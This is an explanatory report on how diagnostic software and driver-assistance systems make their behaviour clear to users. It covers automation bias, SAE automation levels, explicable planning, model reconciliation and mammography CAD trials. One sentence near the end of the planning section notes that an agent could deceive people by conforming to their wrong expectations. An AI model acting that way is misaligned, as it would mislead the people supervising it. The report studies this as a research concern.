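# How Diagnostic Aids and Driver-Assistance Systems Make Their Behaviour Clear to Doctors and Drivers

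## How doctors and drivers share a task with an AI system

In computer-aided diagnosis and driver assistance, a machine does part of a task while a person stays responsible for all of it. Computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) software marks suspicious findings in medical data or proposes a diagnosis, but a clinician decides. Driver-assistance systems warn, brake, steer or control speed, while the driver remains in charge of the car. Both clinicians and drivers have fairly little evidence for judging the machine, and they have the least when it does nothing.

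When a radiologist opens a chest scan, her software normally circles anything suspicious. If it circles nothing, she cannot tell from the missing circles whether the lungs are clear, there is a nodule of a kind the software tends to miss, or there is a disease its makers never built it to find.

Now take a driver on a motorway at 110 km/h, in a car that is steering itself and keeping its distance from the traffic. A stopped vehicle comes into view in his lane. The car hasn't slowed and hasn't sounded a warning. Maybe it has detected the vehicle and will brake in a second or two; maybe it has detected nothing. He covers about 30 metres in every second he spends finding out. (In 2024 two Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles, and people died in both crashes.)

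### Software that helps with a diagnosis

Radiologists have worked with computer-aided detection and diagnosis (CAD) for about 30 years. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, distinguishes detection from diagnosis. Detection software marks a place in the image and leaves the radiologist to decide what is there. Diagnosis software proposes an answer, for example that a lump is probably benign. In older programs, engineers specified which shapes, sizes and textures to look for. Current programs learn their own features from large sets of images, so nobody can give the radiologist a list of what the program responds to. This probably makes a scan that the program leaves unmarked harder to interpret than before.

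The timing of the marks also matters. A "second reader" program shows its marks after the radiologist has searched the image alone, a "concurrent" program shows them during the search, and a "first reader" program shows them before it. The absence of marks is less likely to mislead a radiologist who has already searched the image alone.

Triage software reorders the queue of scans so that a doctor sees likely emergencies sooner. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how clinicians perform with AI support, describes a trial in four stroke centres where software checked brain scans for blocked large arteries and alerted the team by group message. Treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes earlier. If triage software misses an emergency, a doctor still reads the scan in its usual turn.

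A doctor can also describe a case to a language model in ordinary words and get possible diagnoses with reasons for each. Sánchez argues that these answers take much more work to check than a circle on a scan, because a radiologist can check the circle by looking inside it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. He offers this as a hypothesis, but it fits the trials he found. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, live marking by an AI system raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with a language model showed no clear gain.

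### Warnings, emergency braking and partial automation

A forward collision warning alerts the driver that the car may hit something ahead, but it does not brake. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is near and the driver has not braked enough. Both are idle for nearly all of a journey, whereas adaptive cruise control works continuously, holding a set speed and slowing to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control combined with continuous steering is partial driving automation, in which the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

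The industry's common vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineers' standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) names six levels, and a chart by SAE (2021) puts them in plain words:

| Level | Name | What the feature does | What the person must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Warnings and momentary help | Drive |
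| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed control | Drive and supervise |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steering and speed control | Drive and supervise |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing while it drives |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives under all conditions | Nothing while it drives |

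The SAE level applies to the feature in use, so a car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 two minutes later, and the driver has to know which level applies. Emergency braking and warnings do not raise the level, because they act only briefly and do not change the driver's role. SAE defines that role by the system's design, not by what the driver does, so someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver and is failing to do what the role requires.

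The lack of a request to take over means different things at Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 feature must request that the person take over when necessary, so until it does, the person may leave the driving to the car. At Level 2, the lack of a request gives no such assurance. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' association the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes the Level 2 driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning". *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the public-education campaign PAVE, tells buyers that they are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

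Using a Level 2 system, however, can encourage drivers to pay less attention. SAE Update (2022), SAE's magazine, notes that these systems typically work in free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, that the latest offer hands-free driving, and that advertisements present them as a way to reduce stress and monotony. Many carmakers therefore add a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors, usually a camera, to estimate whether the driver is paying attention to the road and issues alerts if not.

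### Mental models and automation bias

A user's mental model of a system is their set of beliefs about what it can do, when it fails and what it will do next. The most important part here is the error boundary, the line between the situations the system handles correctly and those in which it fails. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021), a survey of research on people and AI working together, describes how users form their own picture of this boundary and use it to decide when to trust the system. For example, a radiologist who knows that her software is poor at spotting nodules behind the heart will look there herself.

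Aviation researchers were the first to study what happens when people stop looking for information themselves. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and, in *Automation Bias*, used the term for errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of actively searching for information. More broadly, automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, despite other available evidence. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt, while an error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt. A radiologist who passes over a visible nodule because the system didn't circle it commits an error of omission, as does a driver who sees a stopped vehicle but waits for a prompt.

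*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment by Mosier's group involving a simulated engine fire. 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist recommended it, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes in more detail how such errors arise. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights each. They had to keep a target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges could not.

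Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. Only one of them followed none.

On average, the students thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underrated it, so blind faith doesn't explain their overreliance. This suggests that a general notice saying "this system can make mistakes" may not be enough. The students were undergraduates doing a simplified task, but expertise doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later finding by Mosier's group that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

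Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user sees it and defers to the machine anyway. A remedy for one may do little for the other. For example, a driver who has seen the stopped vehicle but trusts the car to brake does not need a prompt to look at the road. They count an error as bias only if the contrary evidence was available to the user, so a radiologist who misses a nodule that even a careful reader could not have seen has not shown this bias.

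Automation bias can lead to over-reliance, which means following the system when it is wrong. People can also under-rely on a system by ignoring it when it is right. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and used "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have done the job better. False alarms, which are marks, warnings or braking actions when there is no disease or hazard, are a common cause of disuse. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospital staff of life-threatening reactions to infection, in which about 88% of alerts were false. A nurse who learns to dismiss those alerts is responding sensibly to experience, but will sometimes dismiss a real one.

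### Why a better system need not make a better pair

When a system answers a yes-or-no question, there are four possible outcomes. If the system is right, the user can follow it or override it (under-reliance). If the system is wrong, the user can follow it (over-reliance) or override it and correct the error.

The counts below are invented. Each row covers 100 scans, and a reader must call each one "disease" or "no disease" after seeing the software's answer.

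| | Right, followed | Right, overridden | Wrong, followed | Wrong, overridden | Pair correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader A, software right on 90 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Reader B, software right on 90 | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 96 |
| Reader C, software right on 90 | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| Reader B, new version right on 95 | 93 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 94 |

Readers A, B and C use the same software, and the pairs range from 80 to 96 correct. The software does no better with Reader A than it does alone, and it does worse with Reader C. In the last row, the software has improved but the pair has got worse, because Reader B knew where the old version failed and does not know where the new one does. The table is invented, but Zahedi and Kambhampati report that this can happen in practice, and that an AI which is better on its own may be a worse partner if its behaviour no longer fits what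 its user has learned.

The arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *f* the share of its right answers that the user follows, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the user catches. The pair is then right in a share *a·f* + (1 − *a*)*·c* of cases, and it beats the system alone only if (1 − *a*)*·c* is larger than *a·*(1 − *f*). With *a* at 90%, a user who catches all ten errors in 100 cases loses the whole advantage by overriding ten right answers. With *a* at 99%, overriding a single right answer is enough. So the more accurate the system, the less room there is for second-guessing it, and the rarer the errors that justify having a person there. (All this counts every mistake as equal, which a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan are not.)

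Skitka's experiment fits the same grid. Students with the aid got about 11 more events right than students without it on the 88 events where it worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. They scored higher overall, with 88.67 correct out of 100 against 83.68, but only because the aid failed so seldom.

The trial of language-model advice shows the opposite loss, because some correct advice evidently never made it into the physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, gave written cases to 50 physicians, half of whom could use GPT-4, a model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed good suggestions, but the trial did not measure which. The trial was small, with six cases and an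 old model, so it is weak evidence of how a better interface or a newer model would do. It does show that a model can score far higher than physicians on its own without clearly improving their scores when they use it.

### Behaving as expected, explaining, teaching

To help users rely on a system at the right times, designers can change how it behaves, what it communicates during use, or what users learn before they start.

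Explicable behaviour is behaviour that matches what the user expects of the system, so it needs no explanation. If a car begins to slow for a queue at about the point where a careful driver would, the driver doesn't need to be told why. But the expected action isn't always the best one. A planning program needs a formal measure of how far a plan differs from what the user expects before it can weigh that difference against the plan's quality.

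The alternative, according to Zahedi and Kambhampati, is to communicate in order to change the expectation. An explanation here means information given to the user about what the system did or will do, and why. It can be a line of text on the dashboard, or a coloured heat map laid over an image to show which parts most influenced a model's output. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) separates explanations of a single decision from explanations of how the system reasons in general, and stresses that a useful explanation depends on the user's goals, prior knowledge and available time. An explanation doesn't help if nobody has time to read it, and one that is persuasive but wrong could make over-reliance worse.

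Teaching happens before users work with the system. In radiology, Brady and colleagues want users to learn the limits and risks of AI models as well as the principles. Teaching takes no time at the moment of decision, but the user has to remember the lesson then, possibly months later. A software update may also have since changed which cases the system gets wrong.

### Where the clinic and the road differ

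A radiologist can usually spend minutes on a doubtful scan, enlarging it, comparing it with last year's or asking a colleague, but a driver approaching a stopped vehicle has only seconds. Explanations that suit a radiologist are therefore mostly useless to a driver once a hazard has appeared, and a car has to rely more on early warnings and predictable behaviour. More time does not remove automation bias, though. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely, arises when other tasks compete for their attention. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later review that found automation bias in people with only one task, including doctors reading scans for cancer.

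Clinicians have years of training in the task itself and can take courses on the software. A driver may first use a Level 2 system in a hired car, having seen only an advertisement for it. But training gives clinicians less protection than this contrast suggests. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without them. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

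Driving and medicine differ most in how soon an error comes to light. When a car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, the fault shows within seconds, in a serious crash. The driver's own lapses are much harder to notice, because he can look away on a hundred journeys without consequence, and each of them probably makes looking away feel safer. In medicine, the system's errors can stay hidden too. A cancer that both software and radiologist miss may surface only between two rounds of screening, as an "interval cancer", and the radiologist may never hear of it. The Epic Sepsis Model ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. That evaluation, which covered 38,455 hospital stays, found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Staff could not have seen this from its alerts, which they dealt with one patient at a time.

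## A planner built to act as its user expects

A driver who has seconds to judge his car learns most from how it moves. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) starts from the example of a car that changes lanes in a few sharp, exactly calculated movements. This may be the best way to change lanes with the car's sensors and steering, but a passenger who assumes the car has roughly his own abilities will think it reckless. The paper's planning program looks for behaviour that people would expect, even if the resulting plan is somewhat less efficient.

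### Two models of the same car

A planning program works from a model that lists facts that can be true or false, such as that the indicator is on, and the actions the car can take. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true beforehand), effects and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

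Kulkarni and colleagues give the program a second model that represents what the user believes about the car. It has the same format as the car's own model, but its preconditions, effects and costs can differ. For instance, a driver may believe that the car has to signal before it can move over, while signalling is optional in the car's own model. The user expects the plan with the lowest total cost in the user's model.

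The program can't simply carry out that plan, because the user may expect something that the car cannot do or that would be far too inefficient. It therefore searches the plans that work in its own model for one close to the expected plan.

The researchers asked 20 licensed drivers eight questions about how they expected a self-driving car to behave, and built the user's model from the majority answers. All 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. Eleven thought it should not signal when it starts to drift from the centre of its lane, and the researchers left that question out because opinion was so divided. The paper is inconsistent about four-way stops. In its table, 15 drivers wanted the car to wait until the junction was clear, but according to its text, the majority wanted it to go when its turn came. The researchers used the answer in the text for the model.

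A model of the majority may also fit a particular driver badly. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), which shares several authors with the original work, says it is unclear how useful such crowd-built models are when a system deals with one individual.

### From distances to a learned score

The program compares its plan with the expected plan in three ways, each giving a number from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The action distance depends on which actions the plans contain:

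action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans ÷ number of actions in either plan)

The causal link distance applies the same formula to links in which one action makes the next one possible. The state sequence distance compares the situations in the two plans step by step and counts any extra steps in the longer plan as completely different.

The paper's lane-change example shows why one measure isn't enough. In the expected plan, the car signals and then makes three sideways movements. In the surprising plan, it makes the three movements and then signals. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0. If a state consists only of the car's position and whether its signal light is on, the plans differ completely after each of the first three steps and agree after the fourth, so the state sequence distance is 3/4. The surprising plan also lacks a causal link, because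 drivers believe that signalling permits the car to move over.

The researchers still had to find out how much each kind of difference matters to people. They showed simulations of 40 plans to the 20 drivers, who marked each action as explicable or not. Nearly every driver rated eight plans. A plan's score is the share of its actions that a driver marked as explicable. The researchers then trained several statistical models to predict this score from the three distances. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It accounted for about 90% of the variation in the scores, compared with 54% for a simple linear model. The paper does not say whether the researchers tested the model on plans left out of its training, so the 90% figure may overstate its accuracy.

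The search builds plans action by action, always extending the partial plan with the highest predicted score and discarding any plan that exceeds a cost limit. It can't stop at the first complete plan, because adding an action can lower a plan's score as well as raise it. For example, a plan in which a car turns left into a parking space, parks and only then switches on its left indicator looks sensible until the last action. So the search continues within the cost limit and collects plans with better and better scores.

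### What the raters made of it

On all 13 new driving problems, ten people gave the program's explicable plan a higher average score than the plan chosen for efficiency alone. The explicable plan was less efficient in seven of the problems and equally efficient in the other six. A planner that ignores expectations may therefore pick a surprising plan even when an expected one would be just as efficient.

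The second test used a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, which carried drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. The most efficient plan under the robot's model was to take a drink and a device together, while the explicable plan was to make separate trips. On eight new problems, nine raters scored the explicable plans higher, though all of them were less efficient under that model. People's expectations were arguably better here than the model, which evidently gave little weight to the risk of a drink spilling on the electronics.

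The ratings are fairly good evidence that the method produces behaviour closer to what people expect, though the groups were small and the score had been trained on the same kind of judgement the raters gave. The ratings are not evidence of how well people would supervise the car, because nobody had to take over from it, notice a fault or decide whether to trust it.

### The price of a surprise

In the definition that Kulkarni and colleagues give, the best plan has the lowest sum of cost and distance. Adding a weight makes the trade-off adjustable:

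total = cost of the plan + weight × distance from the expected plan

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, credit the weight to a 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who called it the reconciliation factor. A weight of 0 gives an ordinary planner that ignores the user's expectations, and a very large weight gives one that follows them almost regardless of how much worse that makes the plan.

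In an invented case, plan A is a quick, sharp lane change and plan B is a slow one with an early signal. The car could also send the driver a message before carrying out plan A. The message adds a penalty of 1.5, mostly for the attention it takes, and removes the surprise completely.

| | Cost | Distance | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at weight 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 10 | 4 | 11.2 | 14 |
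| Plan B | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Plan A with message | 11.5 | 0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Without the message, the planner chooses A at a weight of 0.3 and B at a weight of 1, switching at 0.5. With the message available, it never chooses B, because A with its message always comes to 11.5. At a weight of 0.3, the surprise adds only 1.2, less than the message would, so the car should make the sharp lane change without sending it. Sending the message is better once the weight exceeds 0.375.

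This works only if the message has a cost below 2, the difference in cost between the plans. That may be realistic on an empty road. If the driver is already busy with a merging lorry, the same message has a much higher cost, and the slow lane change becomes the better choice again. Kulkarni and colleagues also note that explanations in general add to the user's mental load, and that there is sometimes no way to deliver them.

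### Correcting the user's model instead

The message in the example works by changing what the driver expects. Planning researchers call this model reconciliation. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, set out the formal version, which goes back to a 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues. It assumes that the agent's plan is already the cheapest in the agent's own model. The plan looks wrong to the user because a cheaper one exists in the user's model, so the size of the problem is a difference between two costs:

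gap = cost of the agent's plan in the user's model − cost of the cheapest plan in the user's model

An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the gap smaller. Each correction changes one precondition, effect or cost to match the agent's model. A complete explanation reduces the gap to zero, and a minimal complete explanation does so with the fewest corrections.

Suppose a car stays behind a slow lorry. The driver believes that the car could overtake at a cost of 5 and that following has a cost of 8, so the gap is 3. But the system can overtake only where it detects lane markings on both sides, and the driver can see that the markings here have worn away. Telling him that "overtaking needs clear markings" removes overtaking from the plans he thinks are possible. Following is then the lowest-cost plan he knows of, and the gap is zero. The explanation doesn't need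 to correct any other false beliefs he has about the car, because they don't affect this plan.

The car keeps its best plan, and the driver understands it more accurately. However, he has to absorb the correction, and the number of corrections is only a rough measure of that effort. Zakershahrak and colleagues spread a long explanation over the course of the task, giving each part shortly before the action it concerns. A later correction can then make the user doubt an earlier action that he had accepted, so one version of their method chooses the parts so that later ones do not undermine the steps he has accepted. In a simulated rover task, people found the spread-out explanations less mentally demanding and preferred them.

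Sometimes users are surprised because the system cannot find any plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends model reconciliation to problems that have no solution, in systems that combine discrete choices with continuous quantities such as speed. It looks for a small set of constraints that cannot all be met, but could be if any one were dropped. A car using this method might explain a missed exit by reporting that it could not cross two lanes in the remaining 200 metres without braking harder than its limit allows.

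The methods described so far mostly concern false beliefs about what the system can do. A driver approaching a stopped vehicle, however, doesn't know whether the car has detected it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) deals with this kind of mismatch, in which the user and the robot disagree about the current state of the world. Kulkarni and colleagues had excluded such disagreements by assuming that the user knows the starting situation.

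### Expected, predictable and legible behaviour

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three properties that are easily confused. An agent's behaviour is explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the agent's goal expects. It is predictable if the observer can tell which of several possible plans the agent is following towards that goal. It is legible if the observer can tell which goal the agent is pursuing.

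Suppose a driver knows that his car will take the next exit, and a lorry is in the lane beside the car. Pulling in ahead of the lorry or behind it would be explicable, because both are sensible. But he can't predict which the car will do until it speeds up or slows down. If he didn't know about the exit, an early move towards the exit lane would be legible, because it would rule out the goal of staying on the motorway.

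Behaviour can also be predictable without being explicable. In one of the paper's grid examples, a robot takes a detour because its protruding arm might hit a wall. After its first moves, only one route remains, so an observer can predict the rest but still finds it odd.

Predictability is probably the more useful property for a supervising driver, who has to decide during a manoeuvre whether to intervene. The raters in the car experiment, however, marked the actions after seeing the simulation, when the late indicator had already revealed the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that judgements made during a plan can differ from judgements of the whole, because an action that looks strange at first may make sense two steps later.

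Users' expectations also change as they watch the system. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) replaces the fixed distance with the probability that the user's model would produce the plan, and updates the user's beliefs after each action they see. Car owners' expectations presumably change in the same way over a longer period. If a car always brakes later than its owner would, the owner learns to expect it, and the behaviour becomes explicable even though the car has not changed.

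Later work treats behaviour and explanation as two ways to reduce the mismatch between what a system does and what its user expects. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) reserves explanations for behaviour that doesn't fit the user's expectations. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an agent that balances optimal behaviour, interpretable behaviour and explanations, and counts the agent as explicable if the user correctly understands its intention. This test is broader than closeness to an expected plan, and nearer to what Chakraborti's group call legibility.

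### When the expected behaviour is unsafe

A user can expect a robot to do something dangerous. Hanni and colleagues describe a robot that passes a person a box by putting it down in one of two places. The person expects the nearer place, but the box might knock over a cup there. An empty cup would hardly matter, but a full one could spill and cause an electric shock, and the person may not be able to see whether the cup is full. A planner that minimises a weighted total of cost and distance from the user's expectations might still choose the nearer place, because a large enough weight on those expectations overrides any cost. Cost and distance are also measured on different scales, so a designer cannot easily tell what weight is too large.

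Their remedy is to limit the sacrifice. The planner chooses the behaviour that does best in the user's model from those that achieve, from every starting situation, at least a fraction δ of the best possible result in the agent's own model. The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. In the lane-change example, a rule that no plan's cost may exceed the lowest by more than 15% would exclude plan B, whose cost is 20% higher, at every weight.

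In a test, a real robot had to bring a napkin to someone at a table with a vase of water on it. The robot's best plan was to leave the napkin by the vase, out of the person's way. With δ at 0.85, it drove round the table and put the napkin next to the plate, as the person expected. With δ at 0.80, it could move the vase first. The paper reports results from simulations and this robot but no user ratings, so it shows that the planner stays within its limit, not that people find its behaviour natural.

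The approach also requires a lot of computation. Finding every best trade-off on a grid of 20 squares with δ at 0.90 took about 90 minutes on a laptop, though a quicker method found one in under a second.

The 2024 method treats a poor result in the agent's model as a sign of danger, so it does not distinguish slow plans from hazardous ones. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) sets separate limits on safety and efficiency. It also extends the approach to agents that learn by trial and error, which must keep risk low during and after learning.

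Neither version protects against a mistake in the agent's own model. If a car has not detected the stopped vehicle ahead, driving on at full speed scores very well in its model and so passes any limit based on that model. The driver's expectation that the car will brake is then more reliable, as people's expectations were with the drinks and the electronics. Such a limit guards only against the user's errors, which is a problem in partial driving automation because the driver is there to catch the car's mistakes.

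Explicable behaviour can even make that job harder. If a car drives like a careful person in every ordinary situation, its driver has no hint that it will fail in a situation he would find easy. Kulkarni and colleagues mention, as a topic for future work, that an agent could deceive people by conforming to their wrong expectations. A carmaker could unintentionally mislead drivers in the same way by making the ride feel natural.

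### What carries over to diagnosis

Diagnostic software gives one answer per case, and the user comes to know it by the pattern of its answers over hundreds of cases. The three plan distances can't be applied to it because it doesn't follow a path, but the idea behind them can be adapted. One could ask a radiologist to predict what the software will mark on each scan, and use the share of wrong predictions as the distance.

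This would help quantify the trade-off in software updates, which can make a program more accurate but harder to work with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version makes 10 errors in 100 scans and surprises the radiologist on 5, while the new version makes 8 errors and surprises her on 20. With errors as the cost, the total is 10 + 5 × weight for the old version and 8 + 20 × weight for the new one. The old version is better if a surprise counts for more than about 0.13 of an error. The calculation is crude because she would be surprised less often as she got used to the new version.

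Making individual diagnostic answers explicable would be a mistake, however. A car can often reach its goal in several acceptable ways, and in six of the 13 driving problems the expected way was as efficient as any other, but a scan usually has one right answer. Software that shifted its answer towards what the radiologist expected would tend to agree with her even when she was wrong, and a second opinion is useful because it can differ from the first. Designers can reasonably make the software's pattern of answers predictable, for example by having it mark a nodule that it marked on last year's scan and that hasn't changed since.

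Model reconciliation seems to carry over better. A statement such as "this program rarely marks nodules behind the heart" teaches the radiologist the program's error boundary through a small correction to her model that applies to every scan she reads afterwards. The wording has to suit the recipient. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a physician explains the same diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague.

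The planning methods derive their corrections from an explicit list of preconditions, effects and costs. Image-reading programs that learn their own features have no such list, so their developers have to work out the corrections by testing the programs on large sets of scans.

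## Computer aids in reading mammograms

Breast screening offers almost three decades of evidence on how far radiologists come to trust their software. A screening programme X-rays the breasts of all women in a certain age range, nearly all of them healthy, and a radiologist uses the images (mammograms) to decide which women to recall for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer she recalls, and specificity is the share of healthy women she does not recall. She can raise one at the expense of the other by recalling more women or fewer, so a gain in only one doesn't show that the software has helped.

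### The first generation of marks

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammograms in 1998. The public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

The early programs looked mainly for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which appear as white specks, and for opacities, which are denser patches that may be tumours. They marked every spot that looked enough like either, but normally showed the marks only after the radiologist had read the images. In some versions the marks differed in size. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) studied how readers' decisions related to these marks in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*.

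*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, from 2003, reports a test of detection software on 120 old examinations that radiologists had passed as normal. In 31 of the women, cancer was then found before the next screening round. The software placed 340 marks, an average of 2.8 per examination. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 women, but it also marked 73 of the 89 examinations without cancer. When 19 radiologists read the set with and without the software, its marks raised the share of cancers they caught from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women they recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. This trade-off may be acceptable in a set where a quarter of the women have cancer, but it is less favourable in a screening programme, where fewer than one in a hundred does.

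The first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice found mostly drawbacks. Fenton and colleagues (2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during that period. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after CAD was introduced, which means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without breast cancer. The share of positive readings that turned out to be cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%.

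Seven facilities is a small sample, and their radiologists, who were new to the software, may have taken its marks too seriously at first. Many people still expected CAD to improve. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) argued in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that it would become increasingly important if designers paid more attention to some neglected problems.

A later and much larger study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015), compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports no difference in sensitivity or specificity. Radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, but no more invasive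 cancers. The study included 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, so inexperience with the software is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) concludes that CAD raised the cost of screening without benefiting patients.

The false alarms that Fenton's group found did not appear in the later comparison. Radiologists had probably learned to dismiss most of the computer's marks.

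### What the marks teach a reader

Take 10,000 screening examinations, 60 of which show a cancer. Suppose that the software marks 90% of the cancers and 40% of the healthy examinations. (These figures are invented.)

| | Cancer | Healthy | Total | Share with cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked | 54 | 3,976 | 4,030 | 1.3% |
| Unmarked | 6 | 5,964 | 5,970 | 0.1% |
| All | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 | 0.6% |

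The software marks nine in ten cancers, but almost 99% of the examinations it marks are of healthy women, because so few of the women examined have cancer. A radiologist who reads 100 examinations a day sees about 40 with marks, and about one of these every two days shows a cancer. After a few months of following up marks and almost always finding nothing, she will only glance at them.

She also learns that unmarked examinations are almost always free of cancer. Only about one in 1,000 has a cancer, and at her pace she comes across one such case every three or four weeks. If she overlooks the cancer, she may never find out.

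A missing mark is stronger evidence than a mark. A mark multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.25, because 90% of cancers have one, against 40% of healthy examinations. A missing mark divides the odds by six, because 60% of healthy examinations have no mark, against 10% of cancers. A reader therefore has some reason to relax when there are no marks, but six of the 60 cancers are unmarked, and only the reader can find them.

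Better software solves only part of this problem. If the program still marks 90% of cancers but only 5% of healthy examinations, it marks 551 examinations, and nearly one in ten of those is a cancer, so the marks now deserve attention. But the same six cancers remain unmarked, now among 9,449 examinations instead of 5,970, and the reader has even more reason to relax when an examination has no mark.

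Even without software, people are more likely to miss something they seldom find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe describes this effect in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) and puts the prevalence of disease in North American screening at about 0.4%. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), CAD reduces the effect when its marks are accurate, but when the marks are inaccurate, people rely on CAD too much and miss more cancers.

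### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

In Britain in 2004, Alberdi and colleagues gave one group of readers mammograms with CAD output and another group the same mammograms without it. They chose a set with an unusually large number of cancers that the software had handled wrongly. Readers with the software found fewer of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers without it did.

A similar experiment with current software found a large effect. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from England's public breast screening programme read 60 examinations without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the system missed. The median reader caught 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. Half of the readers had at least 14 years of experience.

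The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the system missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with AI (0.44 times a second) than without it (0.47). This fits the idea that they searched less carefully. But an average over the whole image can't show whether they never looked at the cancer or looked at it and didn't report it, which is the difference between the weak and strong forms of automation bias.

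When the system marks a cancer, it can help radiologists look in the right place. *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2025 experiment in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on the regions that contained lesions and their overall accuracy was higher, although there was no clear difference in either sensitivity or specificity alone.

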